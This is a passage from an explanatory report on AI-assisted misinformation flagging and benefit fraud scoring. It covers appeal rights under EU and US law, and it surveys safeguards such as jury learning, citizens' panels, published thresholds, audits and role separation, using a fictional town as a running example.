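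Confirming evidence is much easier than finding it. A reviewer can open the game company's announcement and check the date in a minute, but noticing what the agent overlooked is harder. Caulfield's agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check to a couple of cases himself. Each check took about thirty seconds, but he had to know that the watermark existed.

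Simply letting people outvote a better machine can do harm. Take the method in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks ties. If each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66
- Only the first person is right, and the tiebreaker agrees: 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.75 ≈ 0.07
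- Only the AI is right, and the tiebreaker agrees: 0.25 × 0.88 × 0.75 ≈ 0.17

The total is about 89%, slightly better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 92%, so the people make the result worse. They neither help nor hurt when the AI is right 90% of the time. In practice, people and AI tend to be wrong about the same cases, which makes human votes even less useful.

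Reviewers can still contribute evidence that the machine can't reach. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed contact officials and academics when the information they need isn't available. In Harlow Bay, a reviewer could call the university and ask which houses it had tested.

Reviewers can also judge the standard behind a verdict, which better fact-finding does not settle. One post in Caulfield's set claimed that a back brace caused John F. Kennedy's death, and included an AI-made or AI-edited picture of him having the brace fastened. The agent found that Kennedy did wear a brace and that its role in his death is disputed. The platform's rules determine whether a fake picture of a real brace, attached to a disputed claim, counts as misinformation.

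Even the accuracy figures depend on such rules. Raters in the DeepMind study could mark a sentence "disputed" or "unsupported", but the researchers counted both as "inaccurate". Under that rule, the Harlow Bay post counts as inaccurate if its official label is "disputed". A reviewer might accept every fact the machine found and still think that a disputed warning about lead should stay up without a flag. If she lifts the flag, an audit against the official labels will record that as an error.

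## What can people do when they are wrongly flagged?

Reviewers miss mistakes, so the person affected often has to get a wrong flag corrected. Suppose Harlow Bay is in the EU. A large platform's software rates the water post misleading, and the platform ranks it lower in feeds and adds a warning. The town's benefits agency stops a woman's housing benefit because a model gave her claim a high fraud score. Her employer had reported €1,200 of a colleague's wages under her name. EU law gives the post's author and the woman quite different remedies.

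### From the flag to a complaint

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the platform to first send the post's author a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must name the restriction, the facts it relied on and the rule it believes the post broke. It must also say whether software found the post or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision.

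A vague statement is of little use. If the author learns only that his post broke the misinformation policy, he won't know that the platform relied on the water company's average, or that the university's measurements might change the result. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil liberties group, filed a complaint against Facebook, arguing that generic or vague justifications do not meet the Act's standard.

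The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. The original flag can be fully automated, so this may be the first time that anyone at the platform looks at the post.

Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully reviewers examine complaints. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, but a reviewer could still uphold a flag without checking it. In January 2026, a written question in the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), asked how the Commission enforces the ban on automated complaint decisions. The Commission had preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not let users add explanations or evidence. Under such a system, the author could not submit the university's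 data. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports targets of online abuse, found that some platforms gave users no reference number and some had no internal complaint procedure.

Even so, many complaints succeed. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms since the Act took effect, and says that platforms reversed the original decision in 30% of them, or about 50 million. This percentage can't be read as the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, and the platform itself judges the appeal. The rate varies widely between companies. In figures compiled by the blogger Maynard, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, while the online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%.

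### Winning a dispute without getting the post back

If the platform rejects his complaint, the author can take it to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms bear most of the cost. A body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The author can also go to court.

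Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible. It took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
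| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. RTÉ reported that defaults made up about two-thirds of users' wins in the centre's first report, which ran to August 2025. In the new report, defaults make up 81% of wins, and most of these defaults concern suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. The Sun Malaysia (2025) reported that YouTube said in 2025 the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send content.

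A win by default does little for the user if the platform ignores it. The Appeals Centre still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, does track this. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that people who complained to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in less than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success, but these figures don't make it look very successful. Of the 8,749 cases User Rights received, it rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute fell outside the law's scope.

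In misinformation disputes, this route has mostly served people who want more enforcement, and very few people use it to restore a post that a platform removed. The Appeals Centre reviewed only 12 such removals in the year, and apparently agreed with the platform in all of them. It also reviewed 310 cases in which users wanted a platform to take misinformation down, and sided with the user in 96 (31%), compared with 70% for hate speech.

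One reason is that the centre did not accept disputes about demoted posts or warning screens until March 2026. Before then, it would have turned away whoever wrote the water post, which a fact-check had demoted but not removed. The process is also slow, and a correction after 65 days would reach few of the residents who needed the warning.

### Which labels and notes fall outside these rights?

Users' rights under the Act depend on both what the platform did and why. They cover restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers a post illegal or against its own terms.

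| What happens to the post | Can the author demand reasons and complain? |
|---|---|
| The platform removes or demotes it for breaking its rules | Yes |
| The platform labels it for breaking its rules | Probably |
| Contributors attach a community note | Probably not |
| A chatbot replies that the post is false | Probably not |

The second row is fairly safe because the European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out how platforms report their decisions to a public database, lists "Labelled content" among the restrictions on visibility. But the schema still requires the platform to give illegality or a breach of its terms as the ground. A company could argue that it isn't accusing the author of breaking any rule when its label only links to a fact-check.

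Community notes fit the law even less well, because they don't restrict a post or require anyone to find that it broke a rule. X lets authors request an additional review of a note on their post, but contributors do the review, and X could withdraw the option. If Meta replaces fact-checkers with notes in Europe, people who receive a mistaken correction will probably have no legal right to contest it.

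### The claimant and the fraud score

The woman whose housing benefit stopped can appeal under national law, usually to the agency first and then to a court. Under EU data protection law, she can also ask for a copy of her data, which she should normally receive within a month, and have the record of €1,200 in wages corrected. If that record was the only problem, correcting it may be the most useful thing she can do.

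Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing housing benefit is such an effect. But one of the article's exceptions lets national law authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, so a government can lawfully automate benefit decisions.

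It is harder to say whether a decision is "solely" automated when a caseworker signs it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a version of this question in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to account for the score, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

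The SCHUFA judgment helps the claimant most directly if another body, such as a data company or a different ministry, calculates her score. If the agency calculates it itself, she can argue that its caseworkers merely approve the model's output. In both cases, she needs to know how heavily the caseworkers rely on the score. The best evidence would be how often they depart from it, and the agency holds those records. Even 95% agreement wouldn't prove that they defer to the model, since it might usually be right.

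If the decision does count as automated, she has a right to a real explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that providing a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The claimant could be told, for example, that her score would have been below the threshold without €1,200 in wages, and she would see at once that the wages weren't hers.

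These rules may change. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, but the amendments were still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### When the AI Act's oversight duty begins

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them, such as caseworkers, can understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, reject its output and stop it. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

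The EU AI Act, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council (2024), lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to credit scoring, not to public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a human investigates every flag, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that only translates applications is exempt. These examples closely match draft guidelines from May 2026, which will not be binding even when final, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

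The claimant's model is therefore very likely high-risk, but the duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this type of system because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities' systems already in use on that date have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. If the agency makes no such change, the claimant could be flagged for almost four more years before Article 14 protects her.

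The Act also has two large gaps in coverage. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided annual income by 26, so a European version would probably not count as AI. The high-risk list omits social media moderation, so Article 14 does not help the person who wrote the water post.

Where the duty applies, it binds developers and agencies but doesn't entitle the claimant to have her benefit restored. Another article of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The 2026 changes postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so she probably can't rely on that article before December 2027 either, even though the changes don't postpone it by name.

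### The same two people in the United States

An American claimant would rely mainly on the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking away property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed them to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the safeguard's cost to the government.

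Courts can apply this test to the system behind a decision. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge in Idaho ruled in 2016 that the state's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state later agreed to develop a new formula. Because the case was a class action, the result covered thousands of people who had never filed a complaint. Michigan's claimants also relied on due process when they sued over MiDAS.

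The person who wrote the water post would have no such claim, because the Constitution limits governments and the platform is a private company. He could use whatever appeal process the platform chose to offer.

### Does a successful appeal change anything else?

If the author of the water post wins, the platform restores his post's reach, but the decision covers only that post. The software may have flagged 400 copies, and the people who posted them may each have to complain. The complaint rules don't require the company to retrain the model or change the threshold. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could learn from patterns in the decisions, for example by adjusting thresholds or retraining moderators. That would be sensible. Regulators can also treat compliance with dispute bodies' decisions as a way of reducing systemic risk.

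Some organisations are trying to force this kind of learning. The Slovak group digiQ submitted many disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Appeals Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. The centre then sent examples from digiQ and two other groups to the Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. But as far as the centre knows, platforms have carried out only a handful of the more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases. Organised groups are also better placed to apply this pressure than a resident disputing a single post.

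Challenging the definition is harder still. The Appeals Centre asks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, with some attention to human rights, and does not comment on those policies generally in its decisions. The author of the water post could therefore still lose if the policy accepts only official sources. This limitation affects nearly everyone, because platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms, not on a report of illegal content, according to the Commission.

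Courts can review a platform's terms, but they may leave its definition of banned speech in place. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on removing hate speech because they did not guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to respond. It also held that Facebook could ban speech that the criminal law allows.

The claimant has a somewhat better chance, because a legislature defines benefit fraud and courts can rule on what the legislation means or whether it is lawful. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the decisive change came when the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law. In a separate case in February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for benefit fraud, because it found the system too opaque to justify its intrusion into people's private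 lives. Civil society groups and a trade union brought the case, so no individual claimant had to prove that a particular flag was wrong.

Such cases take years, and someone who has lost her housing benefit can't wait that long. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice alone took more than two years to rule after a German court asked it to.

### Do wide appeal rights slow useful enforcement?

There are serious arguments against making appeals too easy. Scammers can file them as readily as honest users, and rereading old posts leaves reviewers less time for new ones. Platforms also pay the dispute bodies, so a company might decide it is cheaper to leave doubtful posts alone, including many false ones. In benefits systems, continuing to pay everyone who appeals means paying some people who are committing fraud.

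Reviewing complaints takes a lot of work, but the biggest companies could manage it. At three minutes each, 165 million appeals would take 8.25 million hours, which is full-time work for about 2,400 people across all the platforms over two years. The DSA also lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones.

The number of mistakes may be large too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million items. Mistakes also look rarer as a share of everything people post than as a share of everything Meta removes.

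Whether an appeal delays enforcement depends mostly on whether the decision stays in force in the meantime. A complaint under the DSA does not suspend the restriction, so a false post stays demoted while its author appeals. The delay hurts people whose posts were accurate, like the author of the water post. An American welfare recipient who requests a hearing under *Goldberg* keeps receiving payments until the hearing, so the delay costs the government money. The difference seems reasonable, because a person who can manage for two months with fewer readers may not manage without money for rent.

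Appeals can also make enforcement harsher. Suppose a platform considers a wrong flag as bad as a miss, so its threshold is 0.5. If it assumes that appeals will undo half the harm of wrong flags, the formula from the opening section lowers the threshold to 0.33, and the platform flags more posts. But if only one in ten wrongly flagged authors appeals and half of those win, appeals remove at most 5% of the harm, and the threshold should fall only to about 0.49.

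## How can people keep control of the definitions?

A successful appeal usually changes one verdict but not the rule behind it. Anyone who wants to change the rule first has to find out what it is and who wrote it. Several safeguards would make that easier, though researchers have tested few of them on misinformation.

### Written standards with a named owner

A company or agency can write down what its system counts as false, which sources it accepts, and who may change these rules. It can also number and date each version, and attach the version number to every verdict. If version 3 listed the university's measurements of Harlow Bay's water as an accepted source and version 4 did not, the author of the water post could see why the verdict went against him and whom to ask about the change.

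In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 50.4% of fact-checking organisations had formal guidelines for using AI tools, up from 32% a year earlier, and another 27% were drafting them.

*Fact-checking: between efficiency and control* (Fengler, 2026) describes a study of the AI guidelines at 18 fact-checking organisations. The guidelines call for human oversight, accountability and openness about the use of AI, and many prohibit producing content automatically. The researchers found no basic conflict between the guidelines and what fact-checkers said in interviews, though interviewees are unlikely to admit ignoring their employer's rules. The guidelines mostly cover how staff may use AI, not what counts as false, so an organisation could follow all of them and still use software that accepts only official sources.

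News organisations' policies have similar gaps. *Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared 52 policies and found growing agreement on transparency and human supervision, but a lack of attention to dependence on technology suppliers. A supplier's update can change how a tool judges claims without anyone in the newsroom approving it. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that few newsroom policies turn their principles into concrete steps. For example, a policy based on the principle that a person supervises the tool could require the health editor to approve every change to the list of accepted sources, which someone can check.

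It also names an owner. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes newsrooms that back their guidelines with committees from several departments, and others with no formal policy. A committee brings in more points of view, but a single named person is easier to hold responsible.

Even good written rules leave room for disagreement, as the *PremiseCheck* researchers found when they sorted reviewers' comments.

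### Choosing whose judgement the software learns

When labellers disagree, developers usually train the software on the majority's answer, and nobody sees who was outvoted. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method that makes a developer choose openly whose judgement the software should imitate. It works in five steps:

1. The developer collects ratings from many people and records relevant facts about each rater, such as age or politics.
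2. A model learns to predict how each of those people would rate something new, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. It uses the text, the person's own past ratings and the ratings of people in the same groups.
3. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each.
4. The software randomly picks raters who fit those descriptions, predicts their ratings of the new item and averages them.
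5. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

The repeated draws prevent a few unusual jurors from deciding the result. They also show how often a different jury of the same type would have disagreed.

Suppose a company asks people in Harlow Bay to rate posts from 0 (not misleading) to 4 (extremely misleading), and flags posts that average above 2. The model predicts that people in newer houses would rate the water post 2.6 on average, because their own water is fine, and that people in older houses would rate it 1.0.

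| Seats for people in older houses | Seats for people in newer houses | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.60 | Flag |
| 3 | 9 | 2.20 | Flag |
| 4 | 8 | 2.07 | Flag |
| 5 | 7 | 1.93 | No flag |
| 6 | 6 | 1.80 | No flag |

If a quarter of the town lives in older houses, a proportional jury gives them three seats and flags the post. Reassigning two seats reverses the verdict. Gordon and colleagues call the most similar jury that would reach the opposite verdict a "counterfactual jury", and their software searches for it. The person who wrote the water post could use this jury to show how much the flag depended on who was judging.

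X's bridging algorithm could not detect these residents as a group. With jury learning, a developer can directly give them seats on the jury, but only if the data include the kind of house each rater lives in.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on toxic comments, which 17,280 people had rated on a scale from 0 to 4. It predicted an individual's rating with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. A version given only people's groups had an error of 0.81, so members of the same group rate comments differently. The standard model's error was highest for Black raters, at 1.12, and jury learning cut it to 0.65.

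The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, which was 74% White. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual.

The method predicts jurors' ratings without asking the real people about the new post. For panels of ten, the predicted average differed from the real one by a mean of 0.27, which is more than the gap between four and five seats in the Harlow Bay table. Ratings also can't establish how much lead is in the water, so a jury is better suited to deciding whether an accurate claim is misleading. The developer still picks the jury, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a group on purpose, or that a platform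 could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They want companies to publish the jury's composition and let the public try out alternatives.

### Is a representative panel enough?

The obvious way to limit the developer's discretion is to require a jury that mirrors the population. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) tested this with simulations based on the same collection of toxicity ratings, running 2,000 for each mix of people. In each run, they drew a pool of 20 people. For each comment, one randomly chosen member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then measured how much less toxic the remaining comments seemed to each group.

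People mainly benefited when moderators resembled them. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the pool of moderators, but by 12% when men made up 90%. A pool that matched the US population narrowed most gaps between groups, but Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users still benefited least. LGB users benefited as much as other users only when about 40% of the pool was LGB, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided each comment.

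A small group with a distinct view loses most votes even if it has its fair share of seats, as the people in Harlow Bay's older houses did with three seats out of twelve. To give such a group more seats, the company has to decide whose interests deserve extra weight, and it can't settle that with population statistics. Chen and Lee's results may not apply to misinformation, because people might split into different groups when they judge whether a claim is misleading. Their measure also includes what readers gain from removals but not what authors lose.

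If a company saved money by having a chatbot play the jurors, the simulated jury would probably show less disagreement than the town's residents. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among labellers, Xu and Jurgens (2026) advise caution. They report that describing a persona to a language model explains only a small part of how real people's answers vary, and that the models' judgements understate human disagreement.

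### Asking the public

Jury learning predicts people's immediate reactions, while public deliberation gives people evidence and time to argue before they decide, which could change their minds about what the rule should be.

The Oversight Board held a limited public consultation before it advised Meta on expanding Community Notes. It received 23 written comments, eight of them from the United States and Canada and none from sub-Saharan Africa. It also held two round tables with about 30 researchers, fact-checkers, technical experts and campaigners from four continents.

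The consultation influenced the Board's advice. Participants warned about languages with few contributors, organised manipulation and countries where several social divisions overlap, and all three concerns became conditions for expansion. Participants also strongly agreed that notes should not replace professional fact-checkers, but Meta had asked only which countries to leave out, so the Board made no recommendation on whether to keep the fact-checking programme. Whoever writes the question can therefore exclude the most important choice from the advice.

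The participants were also mostly specialists or people with a reason to write in. A citizens' panel would choose ordinary people by lot. In Harlow Bay, 24 residents might hear from the water company, the university and the regulator, then judge whether a warning that mentions only the bad result is misleading when the town's average is safe but some houses are not. They might decide that such a post should get a note about which houses are at risk, but no flag. Their answer could go directly into the next version of the standard.

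Chen and Lee cite research in which representative processes made users see moderation as more legitimate. But people can consider a process legitimate even when it produces a poor rule. Panels are also too slow for breaking news, and a company can ignore them. A company would find that harder if it had promised beforehand to adopt the panel's answer or publish its reasons for refusing.

### Publishing the threshold and its price

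A threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrong flag is compared with a miss. A company that removes posts once their estimated probability of being false reaches 0.8 is acting as if a wrong removal were four times as bad as leaving a false post up. Publishing this ratio along with the threshold lets people argue about the judgement without having to understand the software.

It could also expose thresholds that nobody chose on principle. Suppose a company has enough reviewers for 5,000 flags a day and raises its threshold until the software produces only 5,000. That threshold reflects the staffing budget, and the company would have to defend the ratio it implies or hire more people.

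X publishes the score a community note needs in order to be shown. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was "not possible to provide an exact number" of helpful ratings a note needs. That is fair, since the number depends on who has rated the note, but Meta could still publish the required score.

One objection to publishing a threshold is that spammers could write posts that score just below it. This is a good reason to keep the model private in some cases, but the cost ratio alone would help spammers much less. A more basic weakness is that a threshold's effect can change when developers retrain the model. If scores rise, a threshold of 0.8 will flag more posts. The company therefore also needs to report how many posts it flags and how often the flags are right.

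### Checking what the system left alone

People who review only flagged content can't see what a definition leaves out. How Journalism Thinks, a newsletter, argues that automated fact-checking works best on separate, definite statements that software can compare with a record, while insinuation and strategic omission often go unflagged. It recommends that newsrooms look for patterns in what their tools miss and take those misses as seriously as corrections.

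Misleading posts are rare among the unflagged ones, so an auditor needs an efficient way to find them, such as sampling posts that users have questioned. Suppose users had questioned 10,000 of the posts that the detector in the opening section left unflagged, and these included half of the 1,000 misleading posts it missed. A random sample of 1,000 questioned posts would then contain about 50 misleading ones, from which the auditor could estimate that about 500 of the 10,000 are misleading. A smaller random sample of the other posts is still worthwhile, because some falsehoods fool everyone who sees them.

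This finds the system's misses under the current definition. To test the definition itself, the auditor needs one group of labellers to apply the official standard and a second group to judge the same posts without it and give reasons. If the first group finds 50 misleading posts and the second finds the same 50 plus 30 more, the extra 30 are possible reasons to change the rules. Many might be leading questions, such as "Why is nobody talking about what's in our water?" The auditor should also have both groups judge a sample of flagged posts, because that is where the second group would see the accurate warning about lead.

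Outsiders have done a rougher version of this by starting with accounts known to spread falsehoods. In the Oversight Board's example from the 2024 riots in England, five such accounts drew more than 430 million views, and almost none of their posts received a note. That is a large gap, but the count doesn't show how many posts were false or whether anyone had proposed notes for them.

In public benefits, such audits can burden innocent people, because checking an unflagged claim may mean asking an honest claimant for payslips and an interview, whereas checking an unflagged post requires nothing from its author. An agency should keep these samples small and continue payments during the check.

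### Separating the roles

If one team writes the definition, builds the software, judges the results and hears appeals, the same mistake can pass every check. There is a similar risk with the UK's model for benefit advances, because the department uses caseworkers' decisions both to train the model and to test it.

The fact-checking profession separates some of these roles. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 published criteria, and an advisory board reviews their assessments. A platform could similarly have one group write the standard, another build the software, a third label the test cases, and an outside body hear appeals. That body would also need the power to send a rule back to the group that wrote it.

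Platform funding can undermine this separation. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34.3% of fact-checking organisations' revenue in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Among the participants that reported their share, more than a third got over half their income from it. These organisations judge posts independently, but Meta can end their contracts. Longer contracts or a fund that the platform doesn't control would make them harder to pressure.

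Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The company that deploys the system should remain responsible for the outcome, however many outside groups it involves.

### What fact-checkers recommend

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports on interviews with 29 fact-checkers from organisations operating in 41 countries, who discussed Community Notes and AI note writers between May and September 2025. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many liked its reach and used it to find claims that were gaining attention, but they complained of slow decisions, anonymous contributors and a lack of consistent standards.

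Most wanted to divide the work by how much is at stake. Volunteers would handle claims that someone had already checked and simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new. Professionals would investigate claims that are complex, highly contested or potentially harmful. AI could help both groups with drafting and searching, but people would make the final decisions.

Bozkurt and colleagues used these views to propose a system in which users flag posts, and AI classifies each one and sends it to volunteers or professionals. Volunteers can pass difficult cases to professionals. Nobody has tested the system, and the AI decides who reviews each post first. If its developers define "high stakes" as national elections and epidemics, it would send the Harlow Bay post to volunteers who may know nothing about lead pipes. The definition of high stakes therefore needs the same safeguards as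 the definition of misinformation.

Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers also have a stake in the answer, because Community Notes threatens their authority and future. But the fact-checkers' criticisms of delays and missing notes match the independent evidence.

### A fast lane for certified fact-checkers?

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers could have a "fast lane" within Community Notes. It said the platform could publish their notes automatically, give their votes more weight, or have them check one another's notes.

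Automatic publication would do most to reduce delays. It could have put fact-checkers' corrections on the posts about the Los Angeles vote count immediately.

Giving fact-checkers' votes more weight would have a less predictable effect. In the simplified version of X's formula, ten raters on one side kept the note about the university's lead measurements hidden. One fact-checker who usually rates like those ten could get the note published by supporting it, if that vote counted three times. But a fact-checker who usually rates like the note's supporters would not change the result at any weight. If most fact-checkers fall on one side of the divide, extra weight would rarely break a deadlock.

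The main objection to a fast lane is that it restores gatekeeping. On Community Notes, a note can succeed even if its author has no credentials, and Meta hides contributors' names so that people judge a note by its content. A fast lane would make the author's status matter again, and whoever certifies fact-checkers would decide who can use it. People who already consider fact-checkers biased might come to distrust all notes.

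The objection is strongest against permanent automatic approval. A platform could instead publish a fact-checker's note provisionally, once a second certified organisation had agreed with it, and let contributors vote it down later. Fact-checkers would also have less power under this system than under Meta's old one, because a note doesn't reduce a post's reach. Contributors could still deadlock over removing the note, so the platform would have to decide in advance whether it stays up in that case.

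### One system with all the safeguards

Suppose a social network called Quayside serves Harlow Bay and the towns around it. Its written standard names an editor as the owner. A panel of residents, chosen by lot, must approve changes to the accepted sources and to the seats on the simulated jury. The panel has given people in older houses six of the twelve seats for claims about water. Quayside sends posts to this jury if they score above 0.5. It chose that threshold because it considers a wrong label as bad as a missed falsehood, and it has published this reason.

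The water post scores 0.82 and goes to the jury, whose average rating is 1.8. Quayside therefore adds no label. The water company complains and asks Quayside to stop accepting the university as a source.

| Possible change | Who could make it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the university from the accepted sources | The editor, if the residents' panel agrees | Anyone who reads the new version, and authors whose verdicts cite it |
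| Cut the older houses' seats from six to three | The residents' panel | Anyone who runs the water post past both juries |
| Raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 | The editor, who must publish the new cost ratio | Readers of the ratio, and auditors who find more misses |
| Retrain the model so that its scores shift | The developers | Auditors who run the same old posts through every update |
| Rewrite an official web page that the system relies on | The public body that owns the page | Auditors, if Quayside keeps dated copies |
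| Quietly tell reviewers to favour the water company | A manager, in breach of the standard | The appeals body, if enough authors complain |

The last change is the hardest to detect because it leaves no trace in the standard or the software. The outside auditors might find it by giving reviewers old cases again and comparing the new decisions with the original ones, but an appeals body that sees only a few complaints could easily miss it.

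Quayside's owner could also abolish the panel and dismiss the auditors. Residents would find out quickly, because the standard would change without the panel's approval or the audit reports would stop. They could protest or leave the network, but they couldn't make the owner restore the panel unless a law or contract protected it.
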